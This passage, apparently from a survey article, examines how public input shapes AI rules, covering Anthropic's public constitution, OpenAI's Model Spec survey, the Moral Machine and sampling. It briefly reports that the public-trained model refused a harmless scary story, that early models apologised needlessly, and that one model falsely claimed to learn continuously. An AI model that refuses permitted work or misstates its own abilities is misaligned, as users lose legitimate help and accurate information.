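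Participants had voted for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but nobody had asked them how to trade one against the other. The researchers set that balance themselves when they weighted the training data for the reward model. Early versions of both models were so apologetic that they could respond to "hey" by apologising for previous responses that were "inappropriate and harmful". Too much of the data was about harmlessness, so the reward model rewarded harmless answers far more than helpful ones. The researchers reduced the weight of that data after human evaluations, and found that the balance mattered much more than they had expected.

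The researchers used the same prompts to train both models, which they later called a likely mistake. A principle can influence training only if some of the prompts raise the issue it covers, and Anthropic had not assembled these prompts with the public's principles in mind. A public constitution may therefore make more difference than the experiment showed.

### What the tests found

The table gives the main scores and includes Claude Instant 1.2 as a check that the training had worked. MMLU tests knowledge and language understanding across many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

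| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Elo score for helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Elo score for harmlessness (labelled "Harmfulness" in the published table) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public's principles had no visible effect on the model's knowledge or mathematical ability. For the Elo scores, people talked to two models at once and picked the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo scores come from chess and are essentially Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. The difference in helpfulness was well within the margin of error.

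The last row is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues call it harmlessness in their text, which would mean that raters found the Standard model slightly safer, but harmfulness in their table, which would mean the opposite. When they explain the result, they instead call the Standard model slightly more helpful. The table label is probably the mistake, since the text and the earlier announcement both describe a test of harmlessness. The difference is small either way. A gap of 22 points means winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons, and the researchers describe it as only just statistically significant. The announcement had reported no significant difference.

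The clearest difference was in social bias. A test called BBQ includes questions that the given information cannot answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson had trouble using a phone. A biased model answers with the stereotype. The public model scored as less biased on all nine dimensions tested, which include age, race, religion and disability, and the improvement was especially large for disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggested that the public's principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. The public's many principles about sticking to facts could also have helped on every dimension, since the correct answer to these questions is that there is not enough information. The announcement described the overall difference as clear but small.

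OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion surveys with the answers of different groups of Americans. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. But the public model matched every political group less closely than the Standard model did, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower, which looks odd for a model trained on public input. Huang and colleagues attributed the lower scores to the public model declining to give an opinion more often. If they are right, the result is compatible with participants' wish for an impartial chatbot, since a person can want that without wanting a chatbot that shares their politics.

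The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. The public model did worse on some other prompts. It refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because of the principle favouring the least scary response. Asked whether it could learn new things, it claimed to be learning continuously and getting smarter, while the Standard model correctly answered that its knowledge was fixed after training.

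The researchers linked the false answer to a public principle that favours responses indicating "learning from mistakes and improvement". Training on this principle rewards a model for claiming an ability it lacks, though the principle is reasonable as a hope for AI. Here it seems to have outweighed several principles about honesty. Participants could hardly have foreseen this, because they voted on abstract statements without seeing a model's answers. Huang and colleagues suggested showing people examples in future. These cases show what can happen but not how often, because the researchers had no measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

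### What happened to Claude's constitution

When it announced the project, CIP hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024), the company added one principle from the public process to Claude's constitution. Under this principle, the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic credited it with reducing stereotype bias. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023, before the vote.

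The public process therefore affected a model that people used. But Anthropic chose which of the 75 principles to adopt, and it chose one associated with an improvement on a standard test. It made no comparable announcement about objectivity, although the public's interest in that was much more prominent.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document explaining how it wants Claude to think and behave. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists as authors Askell and Carlsmith, who led the work, along with three other people and "several Claude models". It also acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external names, including two Catholic clergy, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy.

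The new document has more authority than the public's principles had. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so all other training and instructions should be consistent with it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi argued that it is too early to make the text difficult to amend, but complained that the text doesn't specify who controls the amendments.

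Anthropic has continued to ask outsiders for advice. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values* describes meetings in 2026 with religious leaders and scholars, including a rabbi who said the company wanted feedback on the constitution from different wisdom traditions. These people may well give more considered advice than someone voting on 38 short statements, but Anthropic picked them and they have no vote.

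No widely used model appears to run on a constitution that the public drafted. Some developers outside the largest AI companies have chosen their own principles. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. This ties the model to a particular public, but does not necessarily involve consulting that public again. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work. They used custom constitutions at several stages of training to align the model more closely with an institution's values, and acknowledged that it is still subject to the current limits of AI alignment. This approach lets more organisations decide what values a model has, but does not in itself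 give the public a say.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice, in which developers write a constitution once and fix it at training time. It proposes that a national model, with Denmark as the example, should have a constitution that citizens keep revising. This would also preserve some of the disagreement that Huang and colleagues filtered out. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, along with who supported it and why. If opinion on liberty and the common good still divided along social lines after informed discussion, the text could include both views.

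This would let people check whether the same group keeps losing, but someone would still have to decide how a model should act on a contested provision. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could present several positions, follow the majority's wording by default, or refer the matter to a human. They have tested their revision process only with simulated citizens. It remained stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith.

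## OpenAI's grants for democratic input and its public survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI was also working with CIP in 2023, but it paid ten outside teams to try different ways of consulting the public rather than running a single process. Two years later it ran a survey of its own and used the answers to revise the Model Spec. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's products should behave, so the survey could affect far more people than an experimental model. OpenAI's staff decided which of the public's preferences to accept.

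### Ten grants in 2023

OpenAI's call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and decide on an outcome by a transparent method. Each team had about three months and was required to involve at least 500 people, publish a report and release its code.

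Applicants could choose from a list of questions about how models should behave, or write their own. The list asked when, if ever, an assistant should give medical advice, whether it should stay neutral about the views of public figures, and how varied the people should be when somebody requests a picture of "a CEO". OpenAI limited the grants to model behaviour because it could test a policy on behaviour by comparing a modified model with an unmodified one. It cared less about the answers than about finding better processes for reaching them, and it did not intend the results to bind the company, at least at first.

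OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications for its grants from 113 countries. A committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten winners, and the company summarised their work in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

### What the teams collected

Several teams collected opinions on written statements or policies, much as Polis does. Three of them, Collective Dialogues, Energize.AI and Recursive Public, looked for proposals with strong support across divided groups, which is also the purpose of group-aware consensus. Every guideline that Collective Dialogues produced with American participants had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, including those on the divisive subject of vaccine information. But a process designed to find agreement tends to leave out the proposals people disagree on most.

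The Inclusive.AI team gave people voting tokens to distribute across many statements, with more tokens for the ones they cared about more. The kidney scores and the consensus scores do not record how strongly people feel. The team found that people considered voting fairer and more democratic if it showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. The Generative Social Choice team worried instead that a single outcome hides the range of opinion. It used mathematical theory to select a few positions that show the range while preserving some common ground.

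Other teams started from particular situations. The Case Law team held workshops where experts considered a set of scenarios, and it recorded their opinions as dimensions and considerations. These resemble the features of the hybrid approach, although Freedman and colleagues took theirs from the public. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team built a chatbot that presented people with scenarios and turned their responses into value cards, short descriptions of what a person attends to when choosing.

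The remaining teams worked on discussion and on reaching people online surveys miss. Deliberation at Scale ran deliberation sessions about AI policy. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held focus groups online and in person. Ubuntu-AI built a platform that pays African creative workers for contributing to machine learning about their designs and backgrounds.

### What OpenAI learned from the grants

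Many teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Participants may have learned something, or they may have had no firm opinion to begin with. Either explanation weakens the case for relying on any single survey, including the one on kidneys. OpenAI concluded that a good process should be thorough enough to find the values people hold more firmly and recur often enough to detect real changes.

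Recruitment was also difficult. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how models behave. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access, and the teams that did reach them had trouble with the tools. For example, speech recognition software badly transcribed the languages Rappler's participants spoke, such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon.

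Small groups with strong opinions presented another problem. In every session, Collective Dialogues found a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority always outvoted them. OpenAI had asked applicants to give minorities a chance to influence matters that significantly concerned them, and looking for broad agreement does not obviously do this.

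Some participants were nervous about letting AI help write policy, and wanted to know when a process used it. Collective Dialogues used AI to draft clauses but kept other steps for humans, such as expert edits to the clauses or a final vote. It found that the public still considered this process trustworthy and legitimate. Both Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale found that taking part in a session made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

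OpenAI announced plans to form a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into its models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Early findings had led to some changes in the Model Spec, but the company did not think the studies yet reflected broad perspectives.

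### A survey about answers instead of rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, describes a larger exercise with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants saw requests that a user might send to a chatbot, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. OpenAI had written the requests with AI and selected ones where people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Participants saw only example answers and did not read the Model Spec, whereas Huang and colleagues had asked people to vote on abstract rules.

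Each participant reviewed five to 20 requests. For each one, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and then scored a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. Participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own, according to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which later published the rubrics as a dataset. Participants did not see the criteria that others had added, so nobody could be persuaded by another person's idea.

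The Model Spec survey was closer to the kidney survey than to the public constitution, because people judged particular cases and the researchers inferred the general standard. It also fit OpenAI's 2023 definition of a democratic process less well than many of the projects OpenAI had funded, because participants did not exchange opinions, deliberate or decide on an outcome.

### The Model Spec Ranker

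To find out whether participants agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem before answering, and told it to rank the same four answers by applying the document. OpenAI called this the Model Spec Ranker. With GPT-5 Thinking as the reasoning model, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time.

This score is hard to judge without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random guessing would agree with people half the time. But if 80% of participants prefer answer A to answer B, no single ranking can agree with more than 80% of them on that pair. A score of 80% could therefore mean that the Spec has substantial room for improvement, or that it is close to the best a single standard could do for people who disagree.

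The ranker may also have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained the underlying model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. The Spec leaves much open to interpretation. For example, two careful readers could differ widely on how to apply its statement that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help show how much the document contributed.

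The differences in agreement between subjects are more informative than the average. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade each conversation's relevance to each section of the Spec, then calculated agreement for each section from only the most relevant conversations. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about what a model may say about politics, sex and graphic subjects, or how it should criticise pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

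### Turning disagreements into proposals

A ranking shows which answer a person preferred, but the Model Spec consists of written instructions, so a person or program had to infer which instruction would have produced that answer. OpenAI tried two methods, both focused on the largest disagreements between participants and the ranker.

In the automated method, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the revised Spec, and the method kept the proposals that brought these rankings closer to those of participants. OpenAI tried giving the reasoning model large batches of conversations, to find broad patterns, and single conversations, to consider subtler issues. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

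In the human-led method, a researcher read the responses as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address the intention behind each change.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expected future versions to involve more people, and a person cannot read everything as the number of participants grows.

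The automated method has the advantage of testing whether new wording changes the rankings at all, but the result depends on how one model interprets the wording, and OpenAI warned that another model could give different results. The human-led method's test has a different weakness, because a person's reason for liking one answer may not apply to others. For example, someone may say they liked an answer because it gave both sides of an argument about basic income, without wanting every answer about economics to do so. OpenAI conceded that moving from comments on a conversation to a general rule "is not an exact science", and that the only way to be sure would be to ask people about the proposed rule and its effects.

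OpenAI did not ask participants whether it had correctly understood what they wanted the Model Spec to say. It could have asked at least many of them, since Hitzig and colleagues later brought back 685 for a follow-up study. In that study, participants ranked new answers to requests they had already seen, which tested how well the rubrics predicted their preferences but not whether OpenAI had understood them correctly.

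### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. A proposal was a clarification if the Spec's principles already supported what participants wanted but its wording left this unclear. Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not measure.

One accepted proposal clarified the rule on political content. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services to businesses, gives the wording before and after. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content". It was unclear whether "general" described the subject or the audience, so a model might have refused to write in favour of a particular candidate. The new version allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, even if it concerns a specific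 politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.

Two other passages in the October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) match the survey's findings. One instructs the model to offer support when context strongly suggests a risk of suicide, even if the user does not mention suicide. In its example, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay rent asks where to buy a rope. The other is an example in which the model agrees to write a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, with a note that models may critique pseudoscientific practices. Neither passage mentions the survey, and OpenAI could have had other reasons for including them.

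### What OpenAI refused or postponed

Many participants favoured letting the model tailor political content to its audience, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. Participants judged single answers, and a letter written to persuade one undecided voter may seem harmless. The danger comes from sending a different letter to each of a million voters, which no participant saw. OpenAI acknowledged that it had designed the study to reveal preferences about specific requests, without necessarily considering wider effects on society.

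The proposal would also have conflicted with rules outside the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an undated help page, bars users from creating individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one, and from mass-producing campaign messages for a general audience. Users can still get help with a speech that a person will deliver. The accepted clarification affects what a model will write, but the company's usage policies still limit what people may do with it.

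A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI notes that OpenAI had already intended to allow this but postponed it because the safeguards needed more research and product work. In October 2025 the Model Spec still prohibited models from writing erotica outside contexts such as art or science. According to its commentary, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first version in May 2024, and OpenAI was exploring how to offer one. The public and the company apparently agreed on the aim, but public support did not determine when OpenAI would allow it.

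The survey gave participants no reason to consider the safeguards either. OpenAI pointed out that participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the chance that users would become emotionally dependent on a model. This omission is a good reason to doubt that the rankings reflect a considered view about policy, but it resulted from OpenAI's survey design. A longer discussion could have raised both issues.

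### Less influence over higher rules

The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Users can override guidelines, the lowest level, just by how they phrase a request. For example, asking for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Users can override some other defaults by explicit instruction, but neither users nor developers can override the highest rules, which include those against helping to build a bomb. The October version places the rule on erotica at this highest level.

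OpenAI said it was less likely to accept public proposals that affected rules higher in this hierarchy. This is sensible because many of the highest rules protect people other than the user, and a mistake there could be disastrous. But it means that public input has the most influence over defaults, which users can already change by asking the model to behave differently. Someone who dislikes a fixed rule can only try to persuade OpenAI to change it.

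Influence over defaults is still worth having. As OpenAI observed, they are powerful, and many people will never think to change them.

### Who decides after the public has spoken

The kidney researchers also limited the influence of public preferences, by never letting the scores reduce the number of transplants. Within this limit, the scores broke every tie automatically, and nobody reviewed afterwards whether the penalty for heavy drinking was acceptable. OpenAI, by contrast, consulted people without fixed limits and then decided case by case what to accept.

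Fixing the limit in advance gives the public less to decide, but it lets participants know that their answers will count and lets outsiders check that they did. OpenAI's participants could know only that the company would consider their answers.

Reviewing the results afterwards would also have given someone a chance to respond when the kidney scores turned out to affect mainly the patients who were already hardest to match. OpenAI's concern about mass political targeting is similar because the harm becomes visible only when a program applies the same preference many times. The kidney researchers also had an easier decision, since no real patient depended on it.

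OpenAI's reviewers had interests of their own. One stated goal of the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. That goal may often lead to the same decision as protecting the public, but outsiders cannot easily tell which consideration mattered more when OpenAI refused a particular proposal. OpenAI did make its decisions easier to criticise by explaining why it had refused popular proposals and by publishing the survey data.

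A company could combine the two arrangements. It could announce beforehand which defaults the public may change and what support a proposal needs, put the final wording to a vote, and commit to the result. The highest rules would remain outside the vote. This arrangement would at least prevent the company from consulting people and then accepting only what it already wanted. But the company would need a better way to confirm what participants meant, because otherwise a misinterpretation by the ranker would become binding.

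### Public input in 2026

OpenAI had not adopted such an arrangement when it published *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* in March 2026. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from a broad range of departments approve the final text. Dozens of employees have contributed wording. The public can influence the process through feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate consultation, and OpenAI credits such feedback with many changes since 2024. OpenAI also commonly updates the Spec when staff find problems, when company policy changes, and when it has new products.

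In the same article, OpenAI defends having written rules. It argues that if the only instruction were to "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. Published rules do give critics something specific to dispute. OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment as one of its feedback mechanisms, but it continued to approve the text internally.

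## Who is asked, from open websites to sampled panels

The public constitution and OpenAI's survey each relied on about 1,000 people. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that collected moral judgments about machines from 2.3 million people, none of them chosen by the researchers. The site opened in June 2016, and anyone could use it. It went viral, as the researchers had hoped.

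### Judging crashes on the Moral Machine

Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and people or pets would die either way. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group of potential victims had one to five characters from a set of 20, including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them compared humans with pets, more lives with fewer, young people with old, women with men, fit people with large, and higher social status with lower, with two dilemmas for each comparison. The last was completely random. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether a group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas.

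The software varied these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered by comparing how often visitors spared groups with and without it. Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young group's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an elderly group's. Since every choice spares exactly one group, visitors must have spared the young about three times in four.

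The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, in ten languages. Awad and colleagues wanted to compare many preferences across many countries and thought it would be nearly impossible to recruit a representative sample in each country for such a complicated test. Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting system on the same data.

Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the question format produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. If they are right, even a perfectly representative sample of visitors would have given the same misleading impression.

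### Correcting for who visited

Four months after the site opened, the researchers added an optional survey about age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. About one in five visitors (492,921 people) completed it. About 70% of them were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s.

Awad and colleagues checked whether the people who completed the survey had judged the dilemmas differently from other visitors. They also separately analyzed each visitor's first complete session, so that repeat visitors would not count for more. The preferences had the same direction and similar strength in each set of data, but both checks compared visitors only with other visitors.

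To compare American visitors with the American population, the researchers reweighted the visitors' answers. They divided people into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, then weighted each visitor by their cell's share of the census data divided by its share of visitors. For example, if a cell contained 1% of the population but 4% of the visitors, each of its visitors would count as a quarter of a person. The researchers dropped twenty cells that had no visitors, which together held less than 4% of the census data. Reweighting made little difference, except to the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

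This is reassuring, but it assumes that visitors in each cell think like non-visitors in the same cell, which Awad and colleagues called a strong assumption. They also pointed out that nobody had done the same analysis for the other 129 countries in their comparison.

A worldwide average also requires choosing how to weight countries, because the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. One could keep the sample's proportions, weight every country equally, or weight countries by population. Equal weighting counts Luxembourg as much as India, while population weighting lets the largest countries dominate. The researchers considered all three options defensible and open to criticism. The choice matters because preferences differ by region. For instance, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and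 Pakistan.

In their main analysis, Awad and colleagues treated visitors as representative of a "population of interest", people who know about technology and might be early users of self-driving cars. That may describe the visitors fairly well, but it is a questionable group to consult about whom a car should hit, because pedestrians share the road with these cars whether or not they would ever buy one. The researchers themselves warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what society wants, and hoped that governments would organise more inclusive consultations.

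### Paid workers and survey panels

For their kidney study, Freedman and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. They paid 100 people 85 cents each to suggest features and another 289 a dollar each to compare patients, and described both groups as very diverse. The 289 were between 19 and 70 years old, and their politics ranged from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative", but these ranges show only that the sample included at least one person at each extreme.

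Researchers working on language models have more often tried to match their participants to the population. Huang and colleagues used a survey company to match participants to American adults on four characteristics. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman recruited participants in a similar way in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) for their moral graph, a network of the values that people consider wisest in a given situation. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) recruited Americans and Germans to test whether feedback from different groups produces different models.

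| Study | People | Recruitment | Quotas or balance | Exclusions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine (Awad and colleagues) | About 2.3 million, 233 countries and territories | Visitors found the site themselves | None; about 70% men | People who never visited |
| Kidney comparisons (Freedman and colleagues) | 289 | Paid workers on Mechanical Turk | Varied in age, politics and education | No special effort to include patients, donors or surgeons |
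| Public constitution (Huang and colleagues) | 1,002 US adults | Survey company PureSpectrum | Age, gender, income, geography | People unfamiliar with generative AI; no matching on race |
| Moral graph (Klingefjord and colleagues) | 500 Americans | Recruitment site Prolific | Age, sex, political affiliation | Other countries |
| Model Spec survey (OpenAI) | About 1,000, 19 countries | OpenAI recruited them | Varied in age, gender, race, education and AI use | People who cannot read English |
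| Feedback by social group (Ali and colleagues) | 1,095, US and Germany | Prolific | Aimed for balance on gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country | Too few conservatives, gender minorities and older adults |

Huang and colleagues did not match participants on race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They excluded people who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because trial runs without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023.

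The other 42% had not. Matching on age does not correct for their absence, because it fills the places for older people with older people who follow AI news. The panel can have the right number of 70-year-olds and still be missing most of those who have never heard of a chatbot. These people may have different worries about AI, and many of them will probably have to deal with it anyway.

OpenAI included more countries and let people explain their rankings in their native language, though participants had to read the answers in English. About a third of participants lived in the US, which has about 4% of the world's population. The rest were spread over 18 countries, averaging about 37 people each. Even a random sample of 37 people would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The survey can therefore show that a concern exists outside the US, but it gives only a rough idea of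 how common that concern is in a typical participating country. OpenAI acknowledged that its requirements had introduced selection bias and that the sample was small relative to the world's population.

### How millions of answers can be less accurate than 1,000

Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men support a rule, and that women are half of the population. True support is then 50%. If 70% of a website's visitors are men, the site's result will be

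0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%.

With 2.3 million visitors, random variation would change the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result would look precise but be 4 points below the true figure of 50%, and another 2.3 million visitors of the same kind would not bring it closer.

Now suppose that researchers ask 1,000 people chosen at random. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is

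√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

Only about one such survey in 90 would miss the true figure by more than 4 points. The random sample would almost always be more accurate than the website, even though the website has 2,300 times as many answers.

The website's owners could fix this error by giving men and women equal total weight. But suppose visitors of either sex are 5 points less supportive than their sex as a whole, perhaps because people who like technology dislike the rule. The website's raw result would be 41%, and reweighting by gender would raise it only to 45%. The remaining 5-point error is typical of a random sample of just 100 people.

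In the Moral Machine, the surplus of male respondents probably mattered less than in this example. Awad and colleagues report a difference of 0.06 between men and women in their inclination to spare female characters. They call this 0.06 of a percentage point, but they code each choice as 0 or 1 in their regression, so it should mean 6 percentage points. Reducing the share of men from 70% to 50% would then change the overall preference for sparing female characters by about 1.2 points. Both men and women preferred to spare female characters, so reweighting by gender could not reverse that preference.

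The panels for language models were not random samples either. Their members had signed up to take surveys, and matching them on age or income corrects only for differences in age or income. Panels probably still have an advantage over a website like the Moral Machine, because people mostly join them for the money and not out of interest in a particular subject. Huang and colleagues gave up some of this advantage by excluding people who did not follow AI.

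### Three meanings of "representative"

Huang et al. and Klingefjord et al. call their samples representative, meaning that their demographics roughly match the population's. This is easy to check, but demographics are a weak guide to what people think. Ali et al. measured how much people in the same group agreed about whether an answer was toxic, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.33 among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals. Choosing different women could therefore change the results considerably without changing the sample's demographics.

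A sample can also represent a population by covering the range of its opinions, whatever their proportions, and larger samples do this much better. If one person in 1,000 holds some view, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of missing it, while a website with millions of visitors will probably receive it many times. Organisers could therefore use an open website to collect proposals or morally relevant features, and a sampled panel to measure how many people support them, which an open website does badly.

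Other people use the word for a group that includes those whom a decision affects most. A sample that perfectly matches the population's demographics can easily leave them out. If one adult in 500 needed a kidney, a random sample of 289 adults would more often than not include none of them. This was less of a problem for the moral graph, because its scenarios were about more common experiences. In one, a Christian girl asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which participants had mentioned having or considering an abortion themselves.

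### Whether different people produce a different model

Many datasets of human feedback come from crowds of paid or volunteer raters. The paper for one of them, PRISM (2024), describes the feedback as "representative" in its title. But who gave the feedback matters much less if models trained on different people's feedback behave the same way.

Ali and colleagues used a model without safety filtering to answer prompts related to gender, so that raters would see some bad answers. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias. On average, three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

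Some of this disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably describe differences in odds rather than in average scores, because they come from a regression that models the odds of a higher rating.

The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, using the same number of ratings for each group. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were nearly 5 points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and nearly 5 points higher for models trained on White participants'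 ratings than for those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the seven models.

The choice of people changes the model, at least for these prompts. It is less clear that any group's feedback made the model better, although Ali and colleagues describe some of the differences as improvements. They scored the results with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and checked its scores against human experts' scores. If Black participants had a different idea of emotional awareness from GPT-4o-mini and the experts, a model could satisfy them and still receive a low score. Asking members of each group to rate the finished models would help settle this.

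The researchers' technical choices often had larger effects than who gave the feedback. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points compared with an untrained model, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by about 16. This 8-point gap is more than twice the difference between the effects of women's and men's feedback. A company could recruit a balanced panel and then lose much of the benefit when it processes the answers.

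### Affected people and experts

The general public may not be the right group to decide. Huang and colleagues cite research arguing that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. A patient waiting for a kidney may know things about the wait that a healthy survey taker would not think of. Experts also know things that most of the public does not, such as how likely a skin cancer is to return.

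The moral graph gives some evidence that a general sample can learn from its better-informed members. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of their conversations, or about 13. Klingefjord and colleagues found that this value rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had told participants whose experience was relevant. However, it rose only under a ranking method that also counts indirect support, and it slipped slightly by direct votes. The result covers one value in one scenario, so it shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

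There are good reasons not to leave the decision to affected people or experts alone. Patients who need a kidney are competing for it, and a 70-year-old patient has an interest in how much age counts. Most of the public don't know whether they will ever need a kidney, so it is easier for them to be impartial. With a general chatbot, the people most affected are also hard to identify because they change with every request.

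Expertise about facts does not necessarily extend to values. Freedman and colleagues doubted that medical training helps much in deciding how important it is that a patient has small children. Awad and colleagues argued that even if ethicists all agreed on how self-driving cars should behave, their work would be useless if the public rejected the answer and refused to use the cars.

Organisers can give these groups different jobs. Doctors could advise a general panel before it votes, as the kidney researchers recommended. Organisers could also recruit enough extra patients to measure their views, and publish their answers separately so that they don't outweigh everyone else's. If patients and the public then disagreed about how much drinking should count, the people running the exchange would at least know they had to choose between them.

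## Screening out inadmissible features and statements

Even a carefully chosen panel will give some answers that the organisers do not want to use. One person may want kidneys to go to patients of a particular race, another may type nonsense, and a third may repeat what someone else has said. Both the kidney researchers and the team behind the public constitution removed some of the input before combining the rest. This is awkward because the public is consulted so that a few researchers do not settle moral questions alone, but someone still has to decide which of those questions to leave to the public.

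Unlike excluding participants, screening removes only some of their answers and keeps the people in the study. Organisers can also reject answers at the end, as OpenAI did when it refused popular proposals after its survey.

### The public's list of features for kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by letting the public do the screening. They told 100 people how the kidney waiting list works and asked each to name four patient attributes that a new policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team discarded anything that the US exchange's algorithm already considered, such as medical compatibility. They kept a category only if more people thought it ought to count than thought it ought not.

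| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Used in the kidney comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| Behavioural health, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 | Yes |
| General health | 44 | 9 | Yes |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 | No |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | No |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 | No |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | No |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | No |

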